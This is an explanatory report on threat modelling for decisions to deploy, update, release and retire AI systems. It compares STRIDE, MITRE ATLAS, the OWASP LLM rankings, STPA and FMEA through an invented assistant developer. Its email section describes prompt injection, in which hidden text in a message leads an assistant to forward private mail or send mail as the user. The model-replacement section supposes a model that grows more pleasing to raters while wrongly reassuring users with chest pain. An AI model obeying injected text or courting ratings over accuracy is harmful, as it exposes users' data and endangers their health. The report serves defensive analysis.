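# Threat modelling of decisions to deploy, release and maintain AI systems

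## What a threat model is and which decisions it can cover

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, how it would happen and what its makers will do about it. Security engineers developed the practice to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. AI companies have since adopted it to anticipate severe harms that their models might cause or help to cause. In both settings, a threat model usually lists attacks, such as someone stealing an AI model, tricking it or using it for crime. But a developer's own choices can also cause harm without an attacker. It can give a model to the wrong people, publish something it cannot take back, update a running service badly, or withdraw a version that others depend on. Threat modelling can cover these choices too, but the people doing it must first define what counts as a threat.

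### The four questions

Practitioners commonly organise the work around four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, the security consultant Shostack (2024) says the wording developed iteratively between 2006 and 2014, and he defends nearly every word of it. "Working on" confines the analysis to the part that is now changing, whereas a team that asks what it is "building" tends to reopen everything it has already built, when changes are most expensive. The narrower scope suits deployment decisions, since many of them change something already running.

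The second question deliberately avoids the word "threat" so that nobody has to debate definitions and both executives and engineers can answer it. Engineers often structure their answers with a checklist such as STRIDE, which sorts attacks into six categories. The third question has four standard answers: mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to somebody else. A team may also decide to leave something out altogether. Shostack gives the example of a company that considers collecting pictures of identity documents at sign-up but drops the idea because it would have to secure data that it would never use again.

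The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, words the last question differently, as "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack sees the appeal for teams that are just starting, but he objects that "good enough" is hard to define and that the phrase draws attention away from the long run, when the evidence of a good job would be fewer and milder incidents. The long run matters a great deal for a deployed AI system, since it can look sound at release and go wrong months later.

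The questions can also be used outside software. Shostack applies them to crossing a busy street and to corporate decisions, so "whether to release this model" is a valid answer to the first one. The word "we" is a weaker point. Shostack chose it to include the whole team, and he concedes that all threat modelling happens from some perspective. A team that considers only its own perspective can easily overlook people outside the team. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets standards for the Web, therefore adds a question about who may use the system or be affected by it, and tells analysts to ask "who pays the cost when something goes wrong". When an AI assistant goes wrong, the people harmed may include some who have never used it.

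### Two senses of the term

In computer security, the threat is to the system and its owners. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of something such as an application, a host or a piece of data. The Manifesto's definition is also limited to security and privacy. Applied to an AI model, this sense covers an intruder who copies the model or a saboteur who corrupts its training data.

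In frontier AI risk management, which deals with the most capable general-purpose models, the danger often runs the other way, from the system to society. The standard industry definition comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) defines threat modelling as a process for anticipating how threat actors might use frontier AI to do harm and for mapping the pathways to that harm. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) repeats the definition almost unchanged.

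Analysts either start with a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and work back to what a model might contribute, or start with a model's abilities and project forward to possible harm. The Forum recommends doing both. Analysts then fill in the detail with forecasting studies, expert surveys, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies. From this they produce scenarios that list the tasks an adversary would need to complete and the model abilities that would help.

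*FMF Information Sharing*, which describes what the Frontier Model Forum's member companies tell one another, covers both senses. It uses "threats" for attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern" for abilities of the models that could cause large-scale harm to society. W3C similarly distinguishes threats to a system from threats that occur through it. One event can be both, since someone who steals a model harms its owner and may then use it against other people.

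Sources also disagree about whether a threat needs an adversary. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) calls the whole activity risk modelling and keeps "threat modelling" for the part in which somebody intends harm, though it notes that other sources, including a NIST publication, use the term more broadly. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which concerns general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk, also prefers "risk modelling", because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's usage is not quite consistent, since its definition mentions only threat actors but its list of risks includes AI systems that pursue unintended objectives, where there may be no human attacker.

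Much of this disagreement is about labels, but the choice affects which harms get examined. Threat modelling in the narrow sense considers only adversaries, so it omits updates that harm users unintentionally, and other documents may omit them too. Even the Manifesto, which comes from the security tradition, warns against "exaggerating attention on adversaries, assets, or techniques". The rest of this report therefore uses "threat modelling" in the wide sense, which includes harm to the system and harm from it, with or without an adversary.

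### Hazard, harm, likelihood and severity

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an ability of the model or a condition in which people use it. A harm is the damage itself. For example, an assistant's ability to send email is a hazard, and harm occurs when it forwards a patient's test results to a stranger. A risk scenario is the chain of events from one hazard to one harm, and the risk combines the likelihood of that chain with the severity of the harm.

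People often confuse hazard with risk when they talk about AI. Touzet and colleagues complain that most published estimates measure only what a model can do, which describes the hazard but omits how attackers behave, what they target and which defences they face. A high score on a test of hacking skill is one input to a judgement of risk, but the same score could go with very different risks depending on who has the model.

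Another point of confusion is whose harm counts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations of every kind, treats risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, treats it as the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the safety standard, which changes the answers to the third question. It doesn't count transferring or accepting a risk as mitigation, because neither reduces harm. For example, insurance may protect a company financially after it releases a faulty model, but it doesn't reduce the injuries the model caused.

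Sources disagree about how far a threat model should quantify likelihood and severity. W3C regards scoring as optional and wants groups to find the threats first. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. They are at least partly right about deployment decisions, because a developer choosing between a full release and a limited one needs some idea of which is riskier, even if only a rough ranking. It is unclear whether anyone can produce good estimates.

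### How a decision differs from an attack

An attack requires another person or group with a motive, some skill and a way in, and the defender may learn of it only afterwards. A developer making its own decision picks when to act, knows at least roughly what it is about to change, and can still choose otherwise.

Suppose a criminal sends an office worker an email containing hidden instructions for an AI assistant. If the assistant cannot read email, the instructions have no effect. Once its developer connects it to email, the same message, or any variation of it, may work against every user who has turned the feature on. A filter that catches one kind of message stops only that kind of attack, while leaving out the connection stops every attack that depends on it. But people then have to go without a feature they wanted.

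Shostack (2024), in *Inherent Threats*, shows the same pattern with a bank. When the bank puts up a website that works as a brochure, vandals can deface it and fraudsters can imitate it. When it lets customers look up their balances there, the site can leak private information. When it lets them send money, thieves can take the money. Each step is a single product decision, and each opens a class of attacks that was not available before. (Shostack leaves out the protections that banks added along the way, so the example shows what became possible and does not measure how far the risk grew.)

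A decision can also remove a risk. A bank that stopped offering online payments would end theft by that route, even if it caught no thieves. A decision can also enlarge an existing risk without creating a new one. When a developer opens a service from a thousand testers to the whole public, the flaws stay the same, but far more people can exploit them or suffer from them.

Shostack places threats on a spectrum. Accidents, such as a misconfigured server, are at one end, and engineers can simply fix them. Threats inherent in the system's purpose are at the other end. An app that moves money, for example, can move it to the wrong place. No protection against an inherent threat is complete, so developers have to put more of their effort into detecting trouble and responding to it. Trade-offs fall in between, and an accident can become a trade-off over time. If an important client starts to rely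 on an interface that lacks authentication, developers have to negotiate a switch-off date to fix the flaw. Developers therefore have a reason to examine a decision before they carry it out, while it is still easy to change.

An ordinary threat model describes a system as its owners have configured it, so it can cover these decisions as long as somebody redoes it whenever the configuration changes. Even then, the analyst may take the email connection as given and ask only how to defend it, not whether to make it. Touzet and colleagues give an example that starts earlier. Their event tree, a diagram that branches out from one initial event, begins with the public release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can write convincing phishing schemes. Attackers appear only at the next branch, which depends on whether anyone adapts the model for cyber attacks.

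Some decisions cause harm without an attacker. For example, an update can make an assistant worse at recognising a medical emergency, and the only people involved are the developer and its users.

### The decisions at issue

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, whether by the public, by chosen customers or by the developer's own staff. Release is narrower: it means making a model or system available outside the company that built it. Maintenance is everything the developer does to a system in use. Between them these cover the following choices:

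- who gets access: everyone, selected customers or staff only;
- through what channel: the company's own app, an interface that other firms' software can call, or published weights (the numbers that a model learns in training, with which others can run it on their own machines);
- with which affordances, meaning what the deployment lets the model do or lets people do with it, such as browsing the internet, running code or retraining the model for a new purpose;
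- at what pace: all users on one day, or a staged release, which widens access in steps with a check between them;
- when to update the model, rewrite its standing instructions, or tighten or loosen its safeguards;
- what to monitor, and who acts on the findings;
- when to roll back, that is, return a running service to an earlier version;
- when to retire a version;
- how far to use a model inside the company, in research and testing as well as in daily work.

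Many of these are already treated as matters of risk in European guidance. The EU Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes release and distribution strategies, access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users, as well as the model's abilities. Under the Code, variants with different tools or safeguards count as different versions of a model, so a developer can create a new version without changing the weights. The Code's definition of "use" includes the developer's own use, and its monitoring period runs until the developer withdraws the model from the market.

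However, the European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the full risk process applies at major deployment decisions, such as a new release or a significant update. Developers therefore have to work out how small a change must be to fall outside it.

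To describe a decision properly, a developer also has to consider more than the intended use. Ziosi and colleagues want the scope to include unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Listing these scenarios is harder for a general-purpose assistant than for a braking system, because what the assistant can do depends on how people prompt it and what they connect it to.

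### An invented developer and its four decisions

The running example is an invented company that offers a general-purpose assistant with 10 million weekly users. At that scale, even a fault that harms only one user in 100,000 each week would harm 100 people a week. If only one user in a hundred had the faulty version, the expected number would be one person a week. The company faces four decisions.

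It wants to replace the current model with a new version, trained partly on the ratings that users give to answers. The app would look the same, and most users would not know that the model had changed.

It wants to connect the assistant to users' email so that the assistant can read messages, draft replies and send them. The model would stay the same, but its reach would extend to everyone who writes to a user or receives a reply.

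Some of the company's researchers want to publish the model's weights. Anyone could then download the model, run it without the company's monitoring and retrain it, and the company could not recall the copies.

Finally, the company wants to retire the old version, which is expensive to keep running. Some business customers have built products on that version, and some individual users prefer it. The company would also go back to it if the new version failed.

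Analysts can assess such choices in more than one way, and the Manifesto's signatories doubt that any single representation of a system is ideal. In the security view, analysts start from attackers and the assets worth protecting, and work out how the attackers could reach those assets. In the system-safety view, they study how people and machines control a process, and look for the conditions in which making a decision, or failing to make one, would be unsafe. In the threshold view, they trace the paths from hazard to harm and set in advance the limits at which the developer must add safeguards or not go ahead.

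## The security view, which starts from attackers and assets

The security view gives special attention to attackers because they can cause rare failures on purpose. A flaw that ordinary use would trigger once in a billion times may never affect an honest user. *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) explains that an attacker who knows about such a flaw can set up exactly the conditions that trigger it. A low failure rate in normal use is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand an attack.

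The other advantages are practical. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a decade of attempts to get ordinary engineers to model threats. Earlier versions of the company's method had nine or eleven steps, and some told engineers to "think like an attacker", which many found unhelpful. The version described in the paper has four steps (draw the system, list the threats, deal with them, check the result), and people with little security training can finish it. Teams file threats as bugs and countermeasures as features, which developers already know how to handle, and named individuals sign off that the model is complete.

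Hernan and colleagues report that Microsoft's teams almost always found a design problem that might have gone unnoticed until much later. This is Microsoft's account of its own method, and it has no comparison group. Shostack claims only that the approach is useful, not that it is the right one.

### Drawing the diagram and applying STRIDE

The analyst starts by drawing a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. A rectangle represents an external entity, which is a person or system outside the team's control. A circle represents a process, which is running code. Two parallel lines represent a data store, such as a file or a database. An arrow represents a data flow from one element to another. The analyst then adds dotted lines to mark trust boundaries, which separate the parts the team trusts from those it doesn't.

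The analyst can use a few rules to catch bad drawings. Data cannot appear from nowhere or vanish, so every store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads it. Data also cannot pass directly from a person to a disk, so there must be a process in between. The analyst can merge similar elements inside one boundary. Only one side of a boundary should be drawn in detail, because an attacker on the other side does not have to use the software that the team expects.

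Hernan and colleagues use the example of an invented company that collects sales files from its salespeople's laptops and produces weekly reports. Their first diagram includes a database but shows nothing reading from it. The customer never mentioned a reader, but there must be one, and it is another route by which sales figures could leak.

With the diagram finished, the analyst goes through it one element at a time with STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers developed from an internal document of 1999. Each letter stands for a way of breaking a property that a secure system should have:

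| Category | What the attacker does | Property broken |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as another person or system | Authentication |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Does something and plausibly denies it | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Reads something private | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | Availability |
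| Elevation of privilege | Does something reserved for others | Authorisation |

The categories that apply depend on the type of element. A process faces all six. Data flows and data stores face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while external entities face spoofing and repudiation. A data store that holds logs also faces repudiation, since an attacker can delete the evidence. The team can therefore work out from the diagram how many questions it has to answer before it starts, and can tell when it has finished.

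For each threat, the analyst then looks for specific attacks, often using a prepared list of questions. In the sales example, one question under tampering is whether the system would notice a valid message sent twice. It would not, so a salesperson could submit the same genuine figures twice and win a trip to Hawaii. Shostack says teams should consider remedies in this order: redesign the feature, use a standard defence, invent a new one (with caution), or accept the risk.

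A completed diagram doesn't prove that a system is secure. Hernan and colleagues warn that threats often appear only when someone joins two systems, because the connection breaks assumptions that each relied on.

### Assets and attacks specific to AI

Ordinary software treats text from outside as data. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream, so it may follow a command hidden in a document. Security engineers call this prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) gives it as one of the main reasons for adapting older threat modelling methods to AI applications.

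AI systems also contain assets that older diagrams had no symbols for. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), by three Intel researchers, lists eight types: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters (including the weights), the criteria for checking a model, the results of those checks, and the settings that govern design and training. The researchers also grade what an attacker can do to each asset, because control over a part usually gives weaker control over the whole. For example, a stranger who writes an email controls every word of it. Once an AI assistant reads the email, it is only part of a longer prompt, so the stranger can influence the assistant's answer but not dictate it.

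Catalogues of known attacks help analysts consider attacks they would not think of unaided. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's aim at each stage and the technique used. The May 2026 release has roughly 101 techniques under 16 aims, according to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Users can now filter the catalogue to separate mature threats from emerging ones. When MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous supervision, its analysts looked for techniques that many attacks depend on, because blocking one can stop several attacks.

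OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, keeps a shorter, ranked list of ten risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) says the latest edition, published in August, draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert judgement. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Citadelo, there were 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and the incident data counted for 25% of the ranking. Prompt injection would fall out of the top ten on incident counts alone, but experts kept it first. OWASP attributes the low count to heavy investment in defence. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were less common than experts believe.

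Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object to starting from catalogues. A team that works from ATLAS traces the steps of one attack through the product, then repeats this for the next attack. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so this work never ends. They propose that the team record once which assets each weakness exposes and to what extent, then check new attacks against that record. The team can also write down what it assumes about a model it has bought and cannot inspect.

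Starting with assets is an older idea than language models. The process in Microsoft's *Chapter 3*, written for conventional applications, begins with "Identify assets". This approach also works well alongside a catalogue of threats. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a free tool that combines the two in seven steps. The user names the most important asset and the property to protect, then draws the system using a set of 72 AI-specific symbols. The tool extracts the assets from the drawing and looks up threats to them in ATLAS and two other collections. The user then decides which threats are relevant, chooses countermeasures and, if needed, estimates the remaining losses.

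To test ThreatFinderAI, four experts modelled a clinical data platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people with no cybersecurity background then modelled the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI, had found all the relevant threats. However, the tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44. The result suggests that novices can choose well from a good list, but it doesn't show that they would notice a threat missing from it.

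### The email decision

Before the hypothetical developer connects its assistant to email, the data flow diagram is small. The user is an external entity, the assistant is a process and the conversation history is a data store. Four flows connect them, carrying requests, answers, history being saved and history being retrieved. The only trust boundary runs between the user and the company's servers. STRIDE produces 23 questions: two about the user, six about the assistant, three about the history and twelve about the flows.

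The new feature adds the user's email provider as an external entity, a process that fetches and sends mail (the connector), and a store for the keys that open users' mailboxes. It also adds six flows: mail in, mail out, message text from the connector to the assistant, commands back to the connector, and keys in and out of their store. These additions add 29 questions, for a total of 52.

The company also has to decide where to draw the new trust boundary. The most important boundary is on the arrow that carries message text into the assistant's prompt, inside the company's own servers. A boundary around the email provider is not enough, because verifying the provider's identity doesn't make its messages the user's own data. Other people write them. For this reason, Microsoft advises developers to treat the assembly of the prompt as a security boundary.

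STRIDE then yields threats such as these:

- **Spoofing:** a fraudster writes as the user's bank, and the assistant presents the message as genuine.
- **Tampering:** hidden text in a message changes what the assistant does.
- **Repudiation:** a user denies having sent a message, and the logs don't show whether the user or the assistant wrote it.
- **Information disclosure:** the assistant forwards private mail to an attacker.
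- **Denial of service:** somebody floods a mailbox with huge attachments, and processing them exhausts the service.
- **Elevation of privilege:** a stranger whose only power was to write to the user can now send mail in the user's name.

A team could classify prompt injection as tampering or elevation of privilege. Hernan and colleagues would tell the team not to worry about the label, as long as somebody records the threat.

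OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers systems that can do more than their job requires. One of its scenarios is an assistant that only needs to summarise mail but can also send it. OWASP recommends using a connector that can only read mail, granting it read-only access, and having the user review every draft and press "send". Limiting how many messages the assistant can send per hour reduces the damage but does not prevent the attack. SC Media reports that OWASP also tells developers to keep keys out of the model's hidden instructions, on the assumption that somebody will discover those instructions.

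Some practitioners dislike this emphasis on restriction. Larry Maccherone, quoted by ReversingLabs, argues that limiting an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps. That might matter for an agent that repairs software, but it's a poor reason to let a mail assistant send messages unchecked. The company could first launch the assistant with reading and drafting but no automatic sending, which would remove the easiest way for an attacker to get stolen mail out.

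STRIDE is much less likely to uncover failures that involve no attacker. Suppose the assistant confuses two people called Maria and sends one of them the other's salary details. If a million users each let it send five messages a week, and it misaddresses one in 100,000, about 50 messages a week will go to the wrong person. An analyst could file this under information disclosure, but STRIDE's questions lead analysts to look for attackers rather than for a model that picks the wrong name from an address book.

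Over-reliance is even harder to find this way. Users who have approved two hundred good drafts may stop reading new ones, and then the "send" button no longer protects them against mistakes or attackers. An analysis can easily miss this problem by assuming that users will keep checking. Von der Assen and colleagues also tried ThreatFinderAI at a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The participants treated the accuracy of the letters as less critical because an adviser would check each one by hand.

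Microsoft's 2026 guidance partly closes this gap. It tells teams to "start with assets, not attacks", and lists user safety and trust first, then private data and the integrity of prompts and an agent's actions. It covers accidental misuse as well as attacks, including users who overestimate the system, apply its answers outside their intended context or accept errors that the design makes hard to spot. Teams should also decide early what the system must never do. For the email feature, that might mean never sending mail to an address the user hasn't seen.

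The guidance also rejects the usual practice of ranking risks by impact times likelihood, because a one-in-a-million event can happen thousands of times a day in a very large service. Severity should set the priority, and likelihood should determine the kind of response, such as human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. Multiplication would still work if the company counted expected events across all its users. The danger is that someone considers only the rate per message, which looks negligible.

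Microsoft includes harms that STRIDE tends to miss, but it doesn't provide questions for finding them, as STRIDE does for each element of a system. A team has to already know that over-reliance might be a problem before it can ask where in the email feature it would occur. System-safety analysts have a procedure for hazards that involve no attacker.

### Evidence from practice

Researchers have long suspected that academic work on AI attacks assumes unrealistic conditions. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed practitioners about how they used AI and who could access their data and models, and found that access was often restricted. Studies of poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data, assumed that the attacker could alter an impractically large share of it. Studies of model theft assumed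 that the attacker could make an unrealistic number of queries. Practitioners' knowledge of AI security made no difference to the threat models they used.

Those findings are somewhat less reassuring now that attackers can inject prompts through email, which requires neither training data nor thousands of queries. Later studies also test the threat-modelling methods themselves, which the survey did not do. In the most direct test, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to a working system at one small firm (*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*).

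A literature search in June 2025 found 337 papers. Screening titles and abstracts left 137, and reading the full texts left eight. To qualify, a method had to suit generative AI and have been tried in a case study. Only two qualified, so the reviewers relaxed the case-study requirement and added a third. The three methods are an extension of STRIDE for AI offered as a service; ADMIn, which organises attacks by whether they target datasets, models or inputs; and ThreatFinderAI.

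The firm's system reads customers' emails and attachments and writes tailored market reports, so it resembles the invented assistant more closely than most test cases do. It has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. (Plain STRIDE would ask 166 questions about a system of that size.) The researchers concentrated on four processes that involve the language model and on the flows in and out of them, and compared each method's findings with OWASP's 2025 list. Set beside the 2026 ranking that Citadelo reports, the results were:

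| OWASP category | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Methods that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | All three |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | None |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | All three |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing power) | 10 | 6 | All three |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | None |
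| System prompt leakage (renamed "hidden context exposure" in 2026) | 7 | 8 | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a system stores and retrieves text) | 8 | 9 | Not applicable |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | None |

No method found five of the nine categories that applied. The methods did best on what an attacker can put into a model or get out of it. They missed weaknesses in bought-in components, which matter to a firm that relies on another company's model, and excessive agency, which is the main issue in the email decision. The second omission looks worse now that excessive agency has risen to third place in OWASP's newer ranking.

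Seven members of the firm's development team then rated the methods on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven measures, perhaps because it automates some of the work. All three methods scored lowest on socio-technical threats, which arise from how people and the system interact. The developers valued the methods' findings on prompt injection, poisoning and data leaks, and one said the team wouldn't have caught the leaks on its own. To use such a method regularly, they wanted templates, short training sessions, a link to their ticketing system and clear ownership.

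The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. It covers one system at one firm, and the seven developers had read a report on the methods without applying them, so their ratings are first impressions. The researchers matched each threat to an OWASP category themselves and left out doubtful matches, which may have understated the coverage. All eight papers that passed screening date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how Microsoft's 2026 guidance or the Intel method would have performed. Still, all three methods missed the same five categories, so the omissions are unlikely to be due to chance.

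### Whether a wider scope would help

Many security engineers would resist adding over-reliance and honest mistakes to the exercise, and Shostack's history gives them good reasons. People at Microsoft added steps to match their own ideas of what threat modelling should include, without understanding the burden this created. One addition, a scoring scheme called DREAD, produced numbers without defining their scales, which made judgements look like calculations. Shostack estimated that most practitioners had received at most two hours of training in several years. Practitioners could easily fail to finish an exercise that tries to cover every possible harm.

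Wider harms may also have no obvious owner. Shostack says that STRIDE's table of threats concentrates on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues software updates, so an engineer can usually fix them. A software update can't fix a user's excessive trust in the assistant. Microsoft now describes threat modelling for AI as a responsibility shared across engineering, product and design, but each department may leave the work to the others. The small firm's request for clear ownership suggests that this is a real worry.

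These objections are persuasive against vague additions but weaker against specific ones. An engineer can't act on "Users may rely on the assistant too much". But a product manager could be responsible for measuring the share of drafts that users send within two seconds of seeing them, and agree in advance to change the design if it exceeds one in five. The company could also limit the wider analysis to features that need it. Naor Penso, the security chief at the chip company Cerebras, recommends in Help Net Security's *AI isn't one system, and your threat model shouldn't be either* that teams divide AI systems by what they do, what data they touch and how much damage a failure would cause. On that basis, automatic sending would get more scrutiny than a tool that suggests subject lines.

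Security engineers also cannot leave people out of their models altogether. Shostack concedes that failing to model users leads to successful attacks such as phishing, and he says how engineers should model them is an open problem.

The decision to launch is the hardest part to assign. An engineer can close a ticket about badly stored keys but usually cannot decide that the assistant should never send mail. Microsoft advises teams to rethink any feature they cannot defend without unacceptable harm. Somebody needs the authority to cancel such a feature, and a data flow diagram of the email feature does not show who has it.

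## The system-safety view, which looks for unsafe decisions

A system can do harm even when nobody attacks it and every part works as its designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) collects examples. In one, a navy pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft ahead and firing a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile if the chosen one was in a poor position. An antenna stood between the dummy missile and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed instructions, but apparently nobody knew about the substitution rule.

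The Mars Polar Lander crashed after its software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the ground. Sensors on the legs were supposed to signal touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, yet the software's requirements didn't mention them. The software team had also decided to start the program early to spread the processor's load, so it was already running when the legs unfolded.

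Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, explains such accidents as failures of control. People and machines send commands to a process, monitor the results and adjust. An accident occurs when their commands don't keep the process within safe limits. The cause may be a broken part, a person who lacked information, or two people who gave conflicting commands.

Google's engineers now apply this theory to their own services. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a program that cuts the computing allowance of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a new allowance smaller than the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that an engineer could cancel the cut, but the system never notified anyone. During those weeks the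 service was in danger but still working. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

Something malfunctioned in this case, since the usage figure was wrong, but the program that made the cut worked as designed. Falzone and Treynor Sloss claim that most accidents in complex systems arise among parts that all work as designed. They give no count to support "most", and Leveson and Thomas chose their examples to make the same point. The examples still show that such accidents happen, and that someone looking only for attackers or broken parts could easily miss the cause.

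### STPA applied to the model replacement

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step procedure for finding these problems in advance. The invented developer's plan to replace its assistant's model is a good example because it involves no attacker and no new feature. A release committee will decide whether to release the new version to everyone.

The analyst first names the losses, which are outcomes that anyone with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. Here they might include injury to a person, the failure of a business customer's product and damage to the company's reputation. The analyst then names the hazards. STPA uses "hazard" more narrowly than usual, to mean a state of the whole system that would cause a loss in the worst circumstances and that the designers can do something about. At a chemical plant, for example, a release of toxic gas is a hazard but the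 wind is not, because the managers can control only the release. One hazard for the assistant is that it gives advice that would injure people who followed it. Reversing this hazard gives the rule that the service must not run a version that gives such advice, and that if it does, somebody must notice and withdraw that version.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The committee can approve the new version, decide how many users get it, order a rollback and set a date for retiring the old version. Engineers carry out these orders. Feedback comes from test results, user ratings, error rates, complaints to the support team and messages from business customers. Including an order or a source of feedback in the diagram does not mean that people obey the order or that the feedback arrives. Drawing the diagram can already expose a problem, such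 as support staff who hear about injuries but have no way to tell the committee.

The analyst also records what each decision-maker believes about the process they control. STPA calls these beliefs a process model. Thomas (2013) writes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often occur when this model is wrong. The committee might believe that users like the new version because its answers are better, when they like it because it agrees with them more often.

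In the third step, the analyst takes each order and asks how it could lead to a hazard in four ways. Two of the committee's orders might produce these entries:

| Type of unsafe control action | Approving the new version | Rolling back to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The committee rejects a version that would fix dangerous errors in the current one | Nobody orders a rollback while the new version gives injurious advice |
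| Wrongly given | The committee approves a version that plays down signs of a medical emergency | The committee restores an old version with a worse flaw |
| Mistimed or out of order | The committee approves the version before testers have finished | The order comes weeks after the first complaints, or after the company has deleted the old version |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A trial on a few users continues after it has produced bad results | Engineers stop after moving half the users back |

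Refusing or delaying an update can therefore be an unsafe decision too, and a committee could miss this if it saw its only job as keeping bad versions out.

The fourth step is to trace the causes. Falzone and Treynor Sloss sort them into four kinds: the decision-maker behaves incorrectly, the feedback is wrong or missing, the order never arrives, or the process does not respond to it properly.

Suppose the new version is more likely than the old one to reassure people who describe chest pain. The committee sees good test scores and higher ratings from trial users, so it approves the version. But the company trained the model partly on such ratings, so they could rise because the answers had improved or only because they had become more pleasing. A user whom the assistant wrongly reassures may give it a high rating before going to hospital the next day. The committee ignored no warning, but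 it lacked a measure that doesn't depend on whether users liked the answer, such as doctors' assessments of the replies to a fixed set of emergency descriptions. The analysis therefore produces a requirement that the committee see those assessments before it approves a version.

If the fault harms 100 users a week after a full release, each week of delay in rolling back harms another 100. Training slides from SREcon EMEA (2025), a conference for engineers who keep services running, model the decision to roll back with three kinds of feedback: response errors, the timeline of the rollout and complaints that customers escalate. Response errors wouldn't help here, because a server doesn't report an error when it returns a fluent but wrong answer. Complaints could help, but most users don't know that the model has changed, so they will complain only about the answer. If the support team files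 complaints by topic and not by model version, nobody will notice that they rose after the release. The missing feedback is a count of complaints for each version, sent to somebody who can act on it.

The rollback could be late for other reasons. The committee may meet only every two weeks, and the engineer on duty at the weekend may have no authority to act without it. Or the committee may order a rollback promptly, but the company has already retired the old version to save money. The company should therefore keep the old version ready to run until the new one has passed its checks, and allow a named person on duty to restore it. STPA does not estimate how likely the chest-pain fault is; the threshold view covers that.

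### Failure modes and "what if" questions

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that starts with the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe how it works. Analysts list what each part should do, how it could fail, what would follow, why it might happen and how anyone would detect it. They score severity, likelihood and detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number". (Rismani and colleagues say a high detection score means that detection is likely, but engineers normally use a high score for failures that are hard to detect. Otherwise the failures that are easiest to catch would look the most urgent.)

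FMEA would suit some failures in the model replacement, such as a server that crashes while loading the new weights or a safety filter that doesn't start. It is less suited to the unsafe approval, where the tests ran, the ratings arrived and the committee followed its procedure. An analyst could list "committee approves a bad version" as a failure, since FMEA also covers processes, but the method doesn't prompt them to ask what the committee believed or what it wasn't told.

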